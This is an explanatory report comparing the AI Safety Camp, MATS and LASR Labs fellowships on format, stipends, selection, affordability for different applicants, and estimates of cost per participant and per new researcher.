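# Paid and unpaid AI safety fellowships: AI Safety Camp compared with MATS and LASR Labs

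## What AI Safety Camp, MATS and LASR Labs offer and ask

AI safety fellowships are short research programmes for people who want to help make advanced AI systems safe, or keep unsafe ones from being built, but do not yet have a job doing so. Participants usually spend about three months on one project, guided by someone with more experience. AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, is online, part-time and mostly unpaid. MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which is based in Berkeley and London, and London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs are both full-time. They pay a stipend, which is a fixed sum towards living costs rather than a salary.

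Someone with little saved can join AI Safety Camp while keeping their job or degree course, if they can find ten hours a week in the evenings and at weekends. For MATS or LASR Labs, they would have to compete for a place, then leave work or suspend their studies for a quarter of a year. Most of their costs would be covered, but they would have no guaranteed job afterwards. Applying also takes time. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg describes several months of applying for AI safety positions, "mostly unsuccessfully, so far", and reading mentor pages one project after another.

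AI Safety Camp calls itself "a learning-by-doing training program" in which people try out a role. LASR Labs aims to move participants into full-time safety jobs by giving them a published result and evidence that they can do research. MATS aims to relieve a shortage of researchers and of founders of new organisations.

All three therefore hope to change people's careers, and judging whether they do requires a few terms. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person without the programme. Conversion means the programme brought in someone who would otherwise never have entered the field. Acceleration means it helped someone already on their way in to become productive sooner or better at the work. Cost per participant is a programme's spending divided by the number of people who take part, while cost per new researcher is the same spending divided by the number who became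 AI safety researchers and otherwise would not have. For example, a hypothetical programme that spends $500,000 on 100 people and converts ten of them costs $5,000 per participant and $50,000 per new researcher. Marginal cost is the extra spending needed to add one more participant to a programme that already runs. Runway is how long a person or organisation can keep going without new income.

### AI Safety Camp

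AI Safety Camp began in person and later moved online. In a fundraiser for its 10th edition, it reported 251 participants in 74 teams over eight editions and five years, an average of about 3.4 people per team.

Each edition of AI Safety Camp starts with applications from would-be project leads (called "research leads" before the 11th edition), who each propose a project, pick its team and run it. For the 11th edition, from January to April 2026, applicants submitted a first proposal by 28 September 2025. An organiser then helped them improve it, mainly through comments on the document, and everyone who applied on time got at least one call. The organisers judged only the refined version, due three weeks later. They asked how the project's success would make the world safer, whether a remote team could do the work in three months, what harm the project might do, and whether the lead had the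 skill and time to complete it. The harm they most often worry about is that a project will advance AI capabilities more than safety, and they reject any project they think would do so.

AI Safety Camp's bar for leading a research project is fairly low. A year of a PhD, a research internship at a safety organisation, or an earlier programme such as MATS or the camp itself is enough. Leads of projects to stop harmful AI development need experience of overseeing that sort of work, or a solid plan to recruit teammates who have it. Two organisers split the proposals, with Robert Kralisch taking conceptual and technical research and Remmelt Ellen taking projects aimed at stopping or pausing AI development. The camp reported that Kralisch had accepted 19 of 31 research proposals in what appears to be the same round.

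People can apply to join a team only after that. AI Safety Camp listed 27 public projects for 2026 and took applications from 1 to 23 November. The projects included finding recurring circuits inside language models, modelling the routes to an international treaty pausing AI development, and making a YouTube channel about losing control of AI. Each lead sets the entry requirements. The lead of a project on the psychological risks of chatbots welcomed entry-level researchers, while the lead of one on provoking rare, dangerous behaviour in AI agents asked for Python, statistics and machine-learning frameworks. Jonathan Kallay, who wanted to give consumers more leverage over AI companies, closed his project to "rationalists, transhumanists, etc."

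Leads read the applications and choose their own teams, so an applicant's chance of getting in depends heavily on which lead they apply to. In the 2024 edition, leads also interviewed candidates, and AI Safety Camp's organisers helped only when a project drew an overwhelming number of applications. For 2026, leads had until 21 December to decide. An opening weekend followed on 10 and 11 January, then fourteen weeks of work in which teams met weekly and planned their own hours. Final presentations were tentatively scheduled for late April. Some teams continue afterwards, though the organisers advise against promising this at the start.

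AI Safety Camp's time commitment has grown. In 2024 the camp asked team members for at least five hours a week, and each team had a coordinator to schedule meetings and chase tasks. For 2026 its website listed ten hours a week for everyone, or about 140 hours over the project period, compared with 480 hours in twelve 40-hour weeks.

AI Safety Camp offers stipends of $1,500 for a lead and $1,000 for a team member for the entire programme, but only to people who say the money would help their work. When funds fall short, it pays leads first, then team members in low-income countries, then everyone else. For the 10th edition, in early 2025, it put the maximum for these groups at $36,000, $28,000 and $78,000 respectively, and it did not have the $78,000. At the camp's rates, it could pay up to 24 leads and 28 team members in low-income countries, but had no money for as many as 78 others.

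When the camp called for project leads for its 11th edition in September 2025, it had no stipend money. It said that if it received a grant, only participants in low-income countries would get stipends. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, matched a later donation drive, and the camp set the matched money aside for those stipends, reimbursing teams and a small rise in the organisers' pay.

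A 12th camp looks likely for early 2027. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory updated on 4 November, lists team applications as open from 13 to 29 November, which fits the schedule of earlier camps that started in January. The budget in Kralisch's fundraiser for the 12th edition, posted on 9 March 2026, covers organisers' salaries and up to $1,000 per project for tools and compute (computing power for AI experiments), but includes no participant stipends. Anyone joining in January will probably be unpaid unless AI Safety Camp has since received a separate grant.

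### MATS

MATS calls its participants fellows (formerly scholars) and pairs them with mentors, established researchers who supervise their work. The mentors come from AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and from independent groups such as Redwood Research. Applicants choose one or more tracks, each with its own research agenda, mentors and criteria for candidates. Besides technical research, the tracks now cover policy and governance, biosecurity, and founding new organisations. Some mentors publish advice for their own applicants, and cleverhack recommends Neel Nanda's guide.

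The organisers say they look for people the usual pipelines miss, and they accept technical applicants with no machine-learning experience who can show strong reasoning and research potential. MATS estimated that the first application for its autumn 2026 cohort would take one to two hours.

MATS fellows work full-time in Berkeley or London, depending on their mentor. Remote participation is allowed only case by case, for exceptional candidates. MATS covers housing, meals and travel, and gives each fellow an office, a compute budget and a research manager as well as a mentor. People of any nationality can apply, and about half of the fellows are international.

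MATS changed its stipend twice within a year. For summer 2026, it paid $15,000 for 12 weeks, or $1,250 a week, plus a $12,000 compute budget. The autumn cohort, the first since MATS moved to three cohorts a year, ran for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, at $5,000 a month. That is about $1,150 a week, slightly less than in the summer. For winter 2027, from 19 January to 10 April, the stipend is $6,400 a month, which is about $1,480 a week and $17,500 over the programme. The cleverhack directory still lists $1,250 a week for this cohort, probably carried over from the summer. The winter compute budget is up to $8,000 a month on non-technical tracks and $16,000 on technical ones.

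For someone with little saved, the extension may matter more than any of these changes. After the first 12 weeks, fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months, which in the winter 2027 call comes with a stipend of $7,680 a month and continued compute. A full year would add about $92,000 to the initial stipend. MATS says that more than 80% of those who apply for an extension get one, and in its summer 2026 call it said that about 75% of all fellows continue. However, fellows have to decide whether to give up a job before they know if they will get an extension.

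### LASR Labs

LASR Labs is organised around writing an academic-style paper, which every team must submit as a preprint or to a workshop or conference. Participants work in teams of three or four under a supervisor, LASR's word for a mentor. They work full-time and in person at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office shared with researchers from other safety organisations.

The LASR Labs programme lasts 13 weeks. In the first, which LASR calls week 0, participants study a handful of proposed projects and try to work out which would matter most if they succeeded. They then rank their preferences, and the staff form the teams. Participants spend the other 12 weeks on research and writing. LASR therefore admits people before they have a project, whereas applicants to AI Safety Camp apply to a particular project and its lead.

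LASR Labs selects participants through an application, a skills assessment and an interview. It looks for machine-learning engineering experience and strong quantitative skills, but sets no formal requirements. Past participants include undergraduates, engineers with ten years at Google, and chemistry and physics PhDs who had never worked directly on AI safety.

LASR Labs paid £11,000 for its summer 2026 cohort, which ran from 20 July to 16 October. The stipend for winter 2027, from 11 January to 9 April, is £15,000 according to its call for applications, a rise of more than a third for a programme of the same length. LASR also provides food, office space and flights, and helps with visas. It doesn't list housing, so participants have to pay London rent from the stipend. At recent exchange rates, £15,000 is worth more than the roughly $17,500 that MATS pays for its winter programme, but MATS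 also provides housing, so most participants would probably have more left over at MATS.

### The three programmes side by side

| | AI Safety Camp (2026) | MATS (winter 2027) | LASR Labs (winter 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 10 a week | Full-time | Full-time |
| Length | 14 weeks of project work | 12 weeks, with a possible 6–12 month extension | 13 weeks |
| Place | Online | Berkeley or London; remote in exceptional cases | London |
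| Stipend | $1,500 per lead and $1,000 per team member for the whole programme, when funds allow; no funds when the call opened | $6,400 a month (about $17,500 in all) | £15,000 in all |
| Other support | Feedback on project plans; some team expenses | Housing, meals, travel, office, compute, visa support | Food, office, flights, visa support |
| Supervision | Project lead, who also works on the project | Mentor and research manager | One supervisor per team, plus LASR staff |
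| Who selects | Organisers vet projects; leads pick teams | Applicants apply by track, each with its own mentors and criteria | LASR, by skills assessment and interview |
| Size | 27 public projects | 631 alumni across all cohorts | Teams of 3–4; six supervisors in winter 2026 |
| Typical acceptance rate for this kind of programme | About 20% | 3–10% | 3–10% |

The acceptance rates in the last row are rough. They come from a May 2026 LessWrong guide, cited by cleverhack, that covers selective full-time programmes and part-time remote ones as groups, not these three individually. The odds at AI Safety Camp must also vary a good deal between projects. At LASR Labs, six supervisors with one team each would make a cohort of 18 to 24 people. MATS is much bigger. Its count of past fellows rose from 446 in the summer 2026 call to 631 in the winter 2027 call.

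The camp differs from the other two in more than pay. A MATS mentor or LASR supervisor is normally an established researcher, whereas a camp lead may be a second-year PhD student running a team for the first time. Some senior people do lead camp projects, but a newcomer cannot count on getting one. The camp also takes on work that would not fit LASR's technical paper format, such as organising protests against AI companies.

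SPAR, another programme, is part-time and remote like AI Safety Camp. The Anthropic Fellows Program provides funding and mentorship to engineers and researchers working on safety questions. It accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, according to cleverhack's figures.

People can try for MATS and LASR Labs before applying to the camp. For early 2027, MATS closed its applications on 6 September and LASR Labs on 20 September. LASR's offers were due in November, and the camp was due to take team applications until 29 November, so someone whom LASR turned down could probably still have applied to the camp. Anyone who first heard of these programmes in October had already missed the deadlines for both paid ones.

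## Who can afford to take part, and whether pay buys commitment

Lack of money, lack of free time and failure to get selected are harder to get past than a missed deadline, since people can apply again a few months later. A programme that lowers one of these three barriers tends to raise another. AI Safety Camp lets people keep their income but takes up their free time, while MATS and LASR Labs pay stipends but accept few applicants.

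### Lost income

A stipend's hourly value shows roughly how much income it can replace. The programmes don't publish hourly rates, so the rates below are stipends divided by hours, assuming a 40-hour week at MATS and LASR Labs. The MATS stipends come from *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* and *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open*, and the LASR stipends from *LASR Labs Summer 2026 applications are open* and *LASR Labs Winter 2027 applications are open*.

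| | Stipend | Hours | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | $15,000 | 480 | about $31 |
| MATS, winter 2027 | about $17,500 | 480 | about $36 |
| LASR Labs, summer 2026 | £11,000 | 520 | about £21 |
| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | £15,000 | 520 | about £29 |
| AI Safety Camp, lead | $1,500, if funded | 140 | about $11 |
| AI Safety Camp, team member | $1,000, if funded | 140 | about $7 |

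The camp's rates are low for wages, but a participant with a job earns them on top of a salary, which a MATS fellow usually gives up. An engineer on $120,000 a year earns about $27,700 in 12 weeks, so joining MATS this winter would cost them about $10,000 before tax. Free meals and housing would make up some of the difference, though less for someone still paying rent or a mortgage at home. A student with no other work lined up would be better off by the full $17,500 stipend. According to MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which cover its 2025 and early 2026 cohorts, fellows may also owe tax on the stipend, depending on where they live.

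Money can also run short after the programme. During MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort, participants came to see funding as a bigger obstacle to a safety career, and mentorship and finding collaborators as smaller ones. At the time, anyone who wanted to stay for the extension had to find outside funding halfway through. MATS now offers a stipend with the extension, which makes leaving a job less risky.

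### Time and place

AI Safety Camp's organisers present its flexible hours as a main attraction. In *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, they say participants can work from their own time zone "alongside their degree or day job" while they test whether the field suits them. Erik Leklem, who joined a camp project while moving out of a US government career in national security, commented on Manifund's *12th edition of AI Safety Camp* that the camp had done a lot to push him towards full-time safety work.

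Ten hours a week for 14 weeks is still a lot of time. It means working two hours every weekday evening, or more than a full working day each weekend. A member of an earlier camp team, which studied how to keep AI systems from pursuing a goal to extremes, recalled putting in about that much and finding part-time research difficult. People who look after children or relatives, or who already work a second job, may not have that much time. The camp's flexibility lets them choose when to work, but it doesn't reduce the hours needed.

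MATS has sometimes made exceptions to its rule on hours. In the same answers to applicants, it said that "very promising applicants" with other responsibilities could take part in person for 20 hours a week, on a proportionally smaller stipend. It also offered to let people start late or leave early to fit around exams and term dates. Applicants had to raise this themselves, and MATS still expected them at most organised events.

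Moving to Berkeley for MATS is harder for some nationalities than others. Citizens of US visa waiver countries could get approval in three days and stay for up to 90, just long enough for a 12-week programme. Others needed a B-1 visitor visa, which can take much longer. MATS let people who could not get a US visa in time work from its London office, although many of them would have needed permission to enter Britain. For winter 2027, MATS offers help with J-1 exchange visas. LASR helps participants apply under the UK's Government Authorised Exchange scheme.

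### Selection

MATS's stipend helps only the applicants it admits. For winter 2023–24, MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants for its main research phase. The rate varied from 2.6% to 33% depending on the mentor, and most mentors set demanding questions or tasks. MATS defended this selectivity by arguing that mentors' time was scarce. About three-quarters of the mentors it surveyed would otherwise have spent some of that time on their own research. MATS preferred turning away a strong candidate to admitting a weak one, and accepted that the process would discourage some promising people from applying.

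AI Safety Camp received 405 applications for the 32 projects in its 10th edition, or about 13 per project. Its lower bar matters to people who later want a paid place, because programmes such as MATS ask applicants about their research experience. Kanad Chakrabarti, who was returning to the camp for a third year, called it "a decent on-ramp" to intensive programmes like MATS. But someone who can't spare the evenings for an unpaid project misses that experience, and may then have less to show when they apply to a paid programme.

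### How AI Safety Camp rations stipends

AI Safety Camp takes people's word that the money would help instead of means-testing its stipends. Giving leads first priority and team members in low-income countries second makes sense. A team can usually carry on if a member leaves, but losing a lead may end the project. And $1,000 buys much more of a person's time where wages are low.

The camp ran out of money before its 11th edition. Its call for project leads, *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp Virtual*, reserved any late grant for people in low-income countries. Leads had priority for funding a year earlier, but now a lead in London or Toronto could expect nothing.

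For the 10th edition, the camp also told leads about the EA Hotel in Blackpool, which houses people working on projects connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Participants could apply to stay for all or part of the programme, and the hotel's staff had said they would very likely be accepted. Leads could favour team members who could join them there. This could have helped someone who had no job to keep and was free to live in the north of England. The call for the next edition did not mention this option.

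Some institutions do not allow unpaid research placements. According to Imperial College London's *Frequently Asked Questions*, no placement in its undergraduate research scheme can go ahead from 1 January 2026 without a bursary of a set value. If an outside award falls short, the university expects the host department to make up the difference. Such a rule protects students from working for nothing, but it also rules out placements that nobody can fund. AI Safety Camp has no host department to make up a shortfall, and under the same rule it would have had to turn away most participants in its 11th edition.

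### Three invented applicants

Of the three fellowships, AI Safety Camp is the one a software developer with two small children and a working partner could most realistically join. She would keep her salary and could do much of the work after the children are asleep, as long as the weekly meeting fell at a reasonable hour. If she had to hire a babysitter, a team member's stipend would give her about $7 towards each hour, but she would be last in line for it because she lives in a rich country. MATS would take her away from work, and probably from home, for 12 weeks. It covers her own housing, but its call for applications mentions neither childcare nor room for a family. LASR would be manageable if she already lived in London and her employer gave her 13 weeks' leave.

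A recent graduate with no savings and no children can move anywhere, but he can't go three months without income. MATS suits him best because it provides housing and food as well as pay. LASR's £15,000 would also support him, though he might need a deposit for a room in London before the first payment arrived. Both programmes also make him wait. Applications for winter 2027 closed in September for a January start, so he has to earn a living in between with no assurance of a place. If both reject him, he can do the camp alongside whatever job he has found. That's feasible with regular office hours, but if his shifts change he may keep missing team meetings.

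The third applicant is an engineer in Uganda who earns, say, $600 a month. A $1,000 camp stipend would give him about seven weeks' pay for 140 hours of work, and he could take part without a visa or leaving his job. The camp has protected stipends most consistently for his group, although he will probably be unpaid in early 2027, like everyone else. The MATS stipend is more than two years of his salary, so money is his smallest obstacle to joining the full-time programmes. He has to win a place against applicants with better-known degrees and employers, then get a visa in time, since MATS allows remote work only in exceptional cases and LASR runs entirely in person.

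### Stipends as a commitment device

AI Safety Camp's organisers gave two reasons for stipends besides access in the fundraiser for the 11th edition. They called stipends "a commitment device" and said the money lets young researchers concentrate on their projects instead of taking on side jobs. A commitment device makes it harder to back out later, as a deposit does, while not needing a side job gives people more time whether or not they feel bound to stay.

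The argument about side jobs is weak for most people in rich countries, where even casual work usually pays more than $7 an hour. Someone who needs the money would be better off keeping the side job. In low-income countries, the stipend could replace a side job, which further supports the camp's order of priority.

The camp's organisers don't explain how the stipend is meant to keep people committed. Being paid might make participants feel obliged to their team, or they might stay to avoid losing the money. MATS participants did stand to receive less if they left early. Its published terms for 2025 and early 2026 offered $14,400 for completing the programme and proportionally less for taking part for fewer weeks or hours. If commitment were the camp's main concern, it would make little sense to pay only those who say they need the money, since a well-paid engineer can lose interest as easily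 as a student.

Chris Leong, who led a camp project on using AI to give wise advice, wrote in a comment on the fundraiser that the stipend had made him less stressed about money and better able to concentrate on the work. But he credited the weekly meetings, which cost the camp almost nothing, with holding him to the work. Several times they had made him finish something he would otherwise have put off with "eh, I'll do it tomorrow". Leong had reason to be grateful to the organisers and is one of dozens of leads, so his account shows how a stipend can help but not how often it does.

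Tristan Williams, another former lead, thought there was "some reasonable doubt that stipends make sense", but did not explain why. He was much more confident that the organisers should be paid. Leong and Williams may both be right, since a stipend can help the recipient and still be a lower priority than keeping the programme running.

Marius Hobbhahn, who took part in both the camp and MATS, counts low commitment as one of the camp's strengths. Because the camp is online and part-time, people can find out whether AI safety suits them before they give anything up for it. On this view, a participant who leaves after a month because they dislike research has learned what they joined to find out. Their teammates may object, especially in a group of three or four. That objection is strongest when the lead leaves, so the case for paying leads is stronger than the case for paying everyone.

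Completion rates would help show whether pay buys commitment, but none of the three programmes appears to publish them. The closest evidence for MATS is that 50 of the 63 participants in winter 2023–24 applied for an extension, so at least 79% wanted to continue. They had free housing, an office and a mentor as well as a stipend, so their interest can't be attributed to pay alone.

The clearest figures on commitment come from a programme that took deposits from participants instead of paying them. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes TARA, a part-time course with in-person sessions, which accepted 21 of its 46 applicants and asked each participant for a bond of 150 Australian dollars. Those who attended at least 10 of the 14 sessions and completed a project got their bond back with a 15-dollar bonus. Nineteen (90%) did so. If the other two forfeited their bonds, that 300 dollars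 covered the 285 dollars in bonuses.

TARA's result shows that a part-time course can keep nearly all of its participants without a stipend. It is unclear whether the bond was the reason, because everyone paid it and there was no comparison group. People willing to put down a deposit may already have been unusually determined, and meeting in person may have mattered more than the money. A bond can also shut out people who are short of cash, although 150 dollars is small compared with the cost of 14 weeks' unpaid work. AI Safety Camp could try a similar bond at almost no expense, perhaps with a waiver for anyone who asked.

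MATS once came close to running a better test of whether pay increases commitment. Before the winter 2023–24 programme, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda ran an online training phase that lasted about a month. Funds were short, so 24 participants received $4,800 each and 15 received no stipend. The two groups did much the same course at the same time. MATS does not seem to have compared their completion rates, and because it did not assign the stipends at random, even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret.

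### What happened when MATS cut its stipend

MATS has better evidence on how much pay its participants require. In summer 2023 they received $40 an hour from AI Safety Support, a separate organisation. MATS then asked alumni for the lowest rate they would have accepted, and the average was $13.50 an hour. About 35% said they would have come for nothing, and the others averaged $21.79. For winter 2023–24, MATS and AI Safety Support settled on $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month. That was enough for 85% of the alumni surveyed and, according to MATS, more than comparable academic programmes paid.

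MATS estimated that the stipend cut let it accept about 18 more people in a cohort of 63. It heard of one person who would have applied if the stipend had been higher. Participants seemed no less happy after the cut, rating their likelihood of recommending the programme at 9.2 out of 10 on average. Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, adopted the same rate for its winter programmes.

The survey is much better evidence about the people who took part than about those who stayed away. MATS acknowledged that it could not hear from anyone who found even $40 too little, and that alumni already knew how useful the programme had been when they answered. When it asked some of them why their figures were so low, they mentioned savings, other funding, jobs to return to, and the free housing and food. A graduate without savings would have only the housing and food. Even among alumni, about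 one in seven wanted more than $30.

One alumnus would have joined MATS unpaid but valued the stipend as a sign that the programme was serious and expected serious people. Pay may therefore affect commitment before a programme starts, by changing who applies. AI Safety Camp would find it hard to achieve the same effect with $1,000.

MATS has since reversed the cut, at least in cash terms. The winter 2027 stipend is $6,400 a month, which is $40 an hour again if a month counts as 160 hours, as it did in MATS's 2023 calculation.

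MATS also asked its winter 2023–24 participants what they would most likely have been doing without the programme. Twenty-four per cent said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said alignment research with one, 21% said working at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% said taking classes. More than a third would probably have been doing alignment research anyway, presumably supported by a grant, savings or a university. The stipend probably made the most difference to those who would otherwise have had ordinary technology jobs, because they had a salary to give up.

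## What each participant and each new researcher costs

AI Safety Camp costs about a thirtieth as much per participant as MATS. It probably also spends less on each person it brings into the field, but the evidence for that is much weaker, and bringing in new people is not MATS's main aim.

### Cost per participant

In January 2024, AI Safety Camp was close to shutting down for lack of money. Its organisers appealed for funding in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. Hobbhahn commented on the appeal that the camp had less impact than MATS but was "probably about ~50x cheaper", so it was clearly worth continuing. He added that he had done no research on this.

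Another reader took Hobbhahn to mean the cost per new researcher. The appeal put that at $12,000 to $30,000 for the camp, and 50 times as much would be $600,000 to $1.5 million at MATS. Linda Linsefors, one of the camp's organisers, replied that Hobbhahn probably meant the cost per participant, which she put at $600 to $3,000 for the camp and guessed was about $50,000 for MATS, including stipends. On her figures, MATS costs 17 to 83 times as much per participant, so 50 was a reasonable guess, though the range is very wide.

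AI Safety Camp spent $189,000 on its 10th edition in early 2025: $110,000 on salaries for three organisers, $76,000 on stipends, $2,000 on team expenses and $1,000 on software. In late 2025 Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, told potential donors that each additional MATS fellow cost $40,800.

The camp's accounts don't include a headcount. The stipend limits for the 10th edition would cover 24 leads and 106 team members, or 130 people, but some participants presumably didn't ask for money. The previous edition, which had the same format, had 159 participants, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. AI Safety Camp's (2025) list of the 10th edition's outputs names about 125 people on 19 teams, including a few supervisors or facilitators. There were 32 projects, so the total may have been as high as 180.

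| Assumed size of the 10th camp | Camp's cost per participant | MATS's cost as a multiple | Same multiple per hour of participants' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | $1,450 | 28 | 8 |
| 150 | $1,260 | 32 | 9 |
| 180 | $1,050 | 39 | 11 |

The multiples are MATS's figure divided by the camp's, and neither programme has published them. The last column assumes 140 hours per participant at the camp, which asked for at least ten a week, and 480 at MATS. That column is the fairer comparison for a funder who wants research done, because MATS fellows work full-time.

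The table compares the camp's average cost with MATS's marginal cost. The camp's average includes organisers' salaries, most of which it would pay whether 100 people came or 150. MATS's $40,800 probably leaves out much of its spending on permanent staff, so its average cost is likely to be higher, and the gap between the two averages wider than the table shows. One more team member costs the camp about $1,090 if they receive a stipend, including the 9% administration fee, and almost nothing if they don't. MATS has raised its stipend by about $2,500 since summer 2026, which would bring the cost of one more fellow to about $43,000 if nothing else had changed.

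Stipends account for little of the cost gap. They made up 40% of AI Safety Camp's spending, and the $15,000 that MATS paid in summer 2026 is 37% of the $40,800 it spends on each extra fellow. Without stipends, MATS would still spend about $25,800 per extra fellow, against roughly $750 per participant at a camp of 150. MATS costs more mainly because of the other support it provides, such as housing, offices and research managers. AI Safety Camp could pay all its participants their full stipends and still be far cheaper. Its Manifund budget for the 12th edition lists basic running costs of $126,000 before stipends.

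Both programmes also depend on work they don't pay for. MATS mentors volunteer their time. At a camp of 150, participants would put in about 21,000 hours, many of them unpaid.

### How Arb Research estimated the cost per new researcher

A cheap place on a programme is good value only if it changes what the participant goes on to do. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (January 2024), Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research tried to find out how often the camp does this. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment for $10,000. Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are camp alumni. Holton, who had no connection with the camp, carried out the investigation, but the directors and the organisers could comment before publication.

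Holton and Yagudin looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were all online and long enough ago for later work to have appeared. Twenty-one had published nothing on AI before the camp but had published on it since, not counting their camp project and anything that grew from it. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight people (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

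Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from every camp, and 24 replied, about a tenth of the total. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight more said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camp was pivotal only for those four, they make up 1.6% of all 249 participants. Holton and Yagudin thought 7.9% was the most reasonable of the estimates and settled on a range of 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

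They then assumed 100 participants a year and a budget of either $60,000 or $300,000, which gave four estimates of the cost per new researcher. The table below adds the 1.6% rate and the 10th camp's actual spending, assuming 150 participants.

| Share of participants converted | $60,000 budget | $300,000 budget | 10th camp, $189,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 | $12,600 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 | $25,200 |
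| 1.6% | $37,500 | $187,500 | $79,000 |

On Arb's assumptions, a camp without stipends costs $6,000 to $12,000 per new researcher, and one that gives everyone a stipend costs $30,000 to $60,000. The first has a budget of about $60,000, which pays two organisers for four months. The second has a budget of about $300,000, which covers the stipends and pays three organisers for six months. The assessment's headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 comes from the middle two of the original four estimates, so it mixes the two versions. Its low end is a camp without stipends at the low conversion rate, and its high end is a camp with stipends at the high rate.

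The estimates for the paid camp are probably too high. The organisers' larger budget, a total of $313,000, was meant for 165 people, and dividing by 165 instead of 100 lowers the cost per new researcher to between $19,000 and $38,000. We can't tell from this calculation whether stipends are worth paying, because it uses the same conversion rate with and without them. If stipends helped more people stay in the field, the paid camp would cost less per new researcher than estimated here.

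The conversion rate is the weakest part of the estimate. With only eight converts among 101 people, the true rate could be from about 4% to 15% given sampling error. A first publication is also a rough sign of a new career, because it misses people who went into policy or campaigning without publishing and may include some who wrote one paper and left. Holton and Yagudin acknowledged that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, who might have entered the field without it.

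The 1.6% rate is almost certainly too low an estimate from the survey, because it counts the 225 participants who did not respond as failures. But it is not a lower bound, since the four respondents it counts as successes may have been wrong about what they would have done otherwise. The count of four is also slightly uncertain, because the assessment later refers to five such respondents and describes Leech, one of Arb's own directors, as typical of them.

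Holton and Yagudin compared the camp with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid people an average of $53,000 a year to build their skills. Even if every grant had produced a new researcher, the camp would be cheaper per new researcher at a conversion rate of 5–10%. At a rate of 1.6% and the 10th camp's spending, it would be more expensive. Supporting a researcher afterwards costs about a further $80,000 a year, based on the fund's figures.

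### Why MATS has no comparable figure

Holton and Yagudin could not find a conversion rate for MATS, and MATS has not published one since. Its best-known outcome figures are that 80% of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety and 10% have founded an organisation or team. LASR Labs says in its recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Many of these alumni might have entered the field anyway, as more than a third of one MATS cohort expected.

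If Arb's main estimate of the camp's conversion rate is roughly right, conversion alone cannot justify MATS's cost. Even if MATS converted every fellow, it would spend at least $40,800 per new researcher, compared with $12,600 to $25,200 at the 10th camp. MATS could spend less per new researcher than the camp only if the camp's true conversion rate were much lower. If that rate were 1.6%, MATS would need to convert just over half its fellows to match the camp's cost per new researcher.

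Commenting on Arb's assessment, Kidd wrote that much of MATS's impact comes from speeding up researchers' development. He does not claim that the programme mainly converts people to AI safety. Training a researcher is slow, many drop out, and they have to learn much of the skill by working with an experienced mentor. Without MATS, he argued, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. Linsefors agreed that this fairly described the alternative to MATS, but not the alternative to AI Safety Camp.

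Acceleration also has value, which we can roughly estimate from the Long-Term Future Fund's figures. If a year of a researcher's work costs $80,000, then $40,800 buys about six months, so MATS would cover its cost through acceleration alone if it gave the average fellow the equivalent of six extra months of competent research. That seems achievable for someone who would otherwise have spent a year looking for a mentor, though this estimate leaves out what the mentor could have done with the time.

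In MATS's own alumni survey, about 10% of respondents said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. "Possibly" is a weak answer to group with "probably", and fewer than half of the alumni surveyed replied. The figures suggest that MATS speeds up research but don't show by how much.

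Some people also attend both AI Safety Camp and MATS, so each programme can count the same success. One camp alumnus described leaving a job, spending four months on a camp project, attending MATS twice and then living on a grant as an independent researcher. Both programmes also have ties to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The camp counts two of Apollo's founders among its alumni, and Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, says the organisation "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

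Kidd pointed out that it is hard to divide the credit by Shapley value, a method from game theory. Each contributor gets the average of what it adds across every order in which the contributors could have joined. If a person needed both the camp and MATS to become a researcher, each program would get half the credit, but nobody knows whether that person needed both.

Holton agreed with Kidd that the programmes are "complements rather than substitutes", because many people go on to MATS after the camp. Linsefors accepted that they complement each other but rejected the idea of a single pipeline. She said that people join the camp at very different stages, and that some return as team members after leading a project. The assessment also left out the camp's role in training people to lead research. Kidd thought this benefit was important, and he considered good leads scarcer than good engineers.

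### Comparison groups and random admission

Comparing participants with similar people who did not take part would help to settle how much either programme changes careers. In 2026 an evaluation specialist new to AI safety reviewed 17 talent programmes, including the camp, MATS and LASR Labs, and found that none had published such a comparison. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. The reviewer used AI to find and extract each programme's claims, then checked every figure against the live page. The review covers only what programmes have made public, and some may have done better work privately.

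The reviewer also asked whether someone equally good would otherwise have filled each graduate's job. If so, the programme has changed who works in the field without making it larger. Arb's assessment doesn't address this, so even its 5–10% figure may overstate how much the camp adds to the field.

As a remedy, the reviewer proposed comparing people who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, a method called regression discontinuity. Applicants just either side of a cutoff should be much alike, so a later difference in their careers is probably due to the programme. Programmes already hold the application scores, and anyone can look up who works full-time on AI safety 18 months later. The method would suit LASR Labs, which selects its participants centrally, though its cohorts are small and it would have to pool several. It would be harder to use at the camp, where each lead judges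 applicants in their own way. At either programme, it would measure the effect only on borderline applicants, who may matter less than a few exceptional ones.

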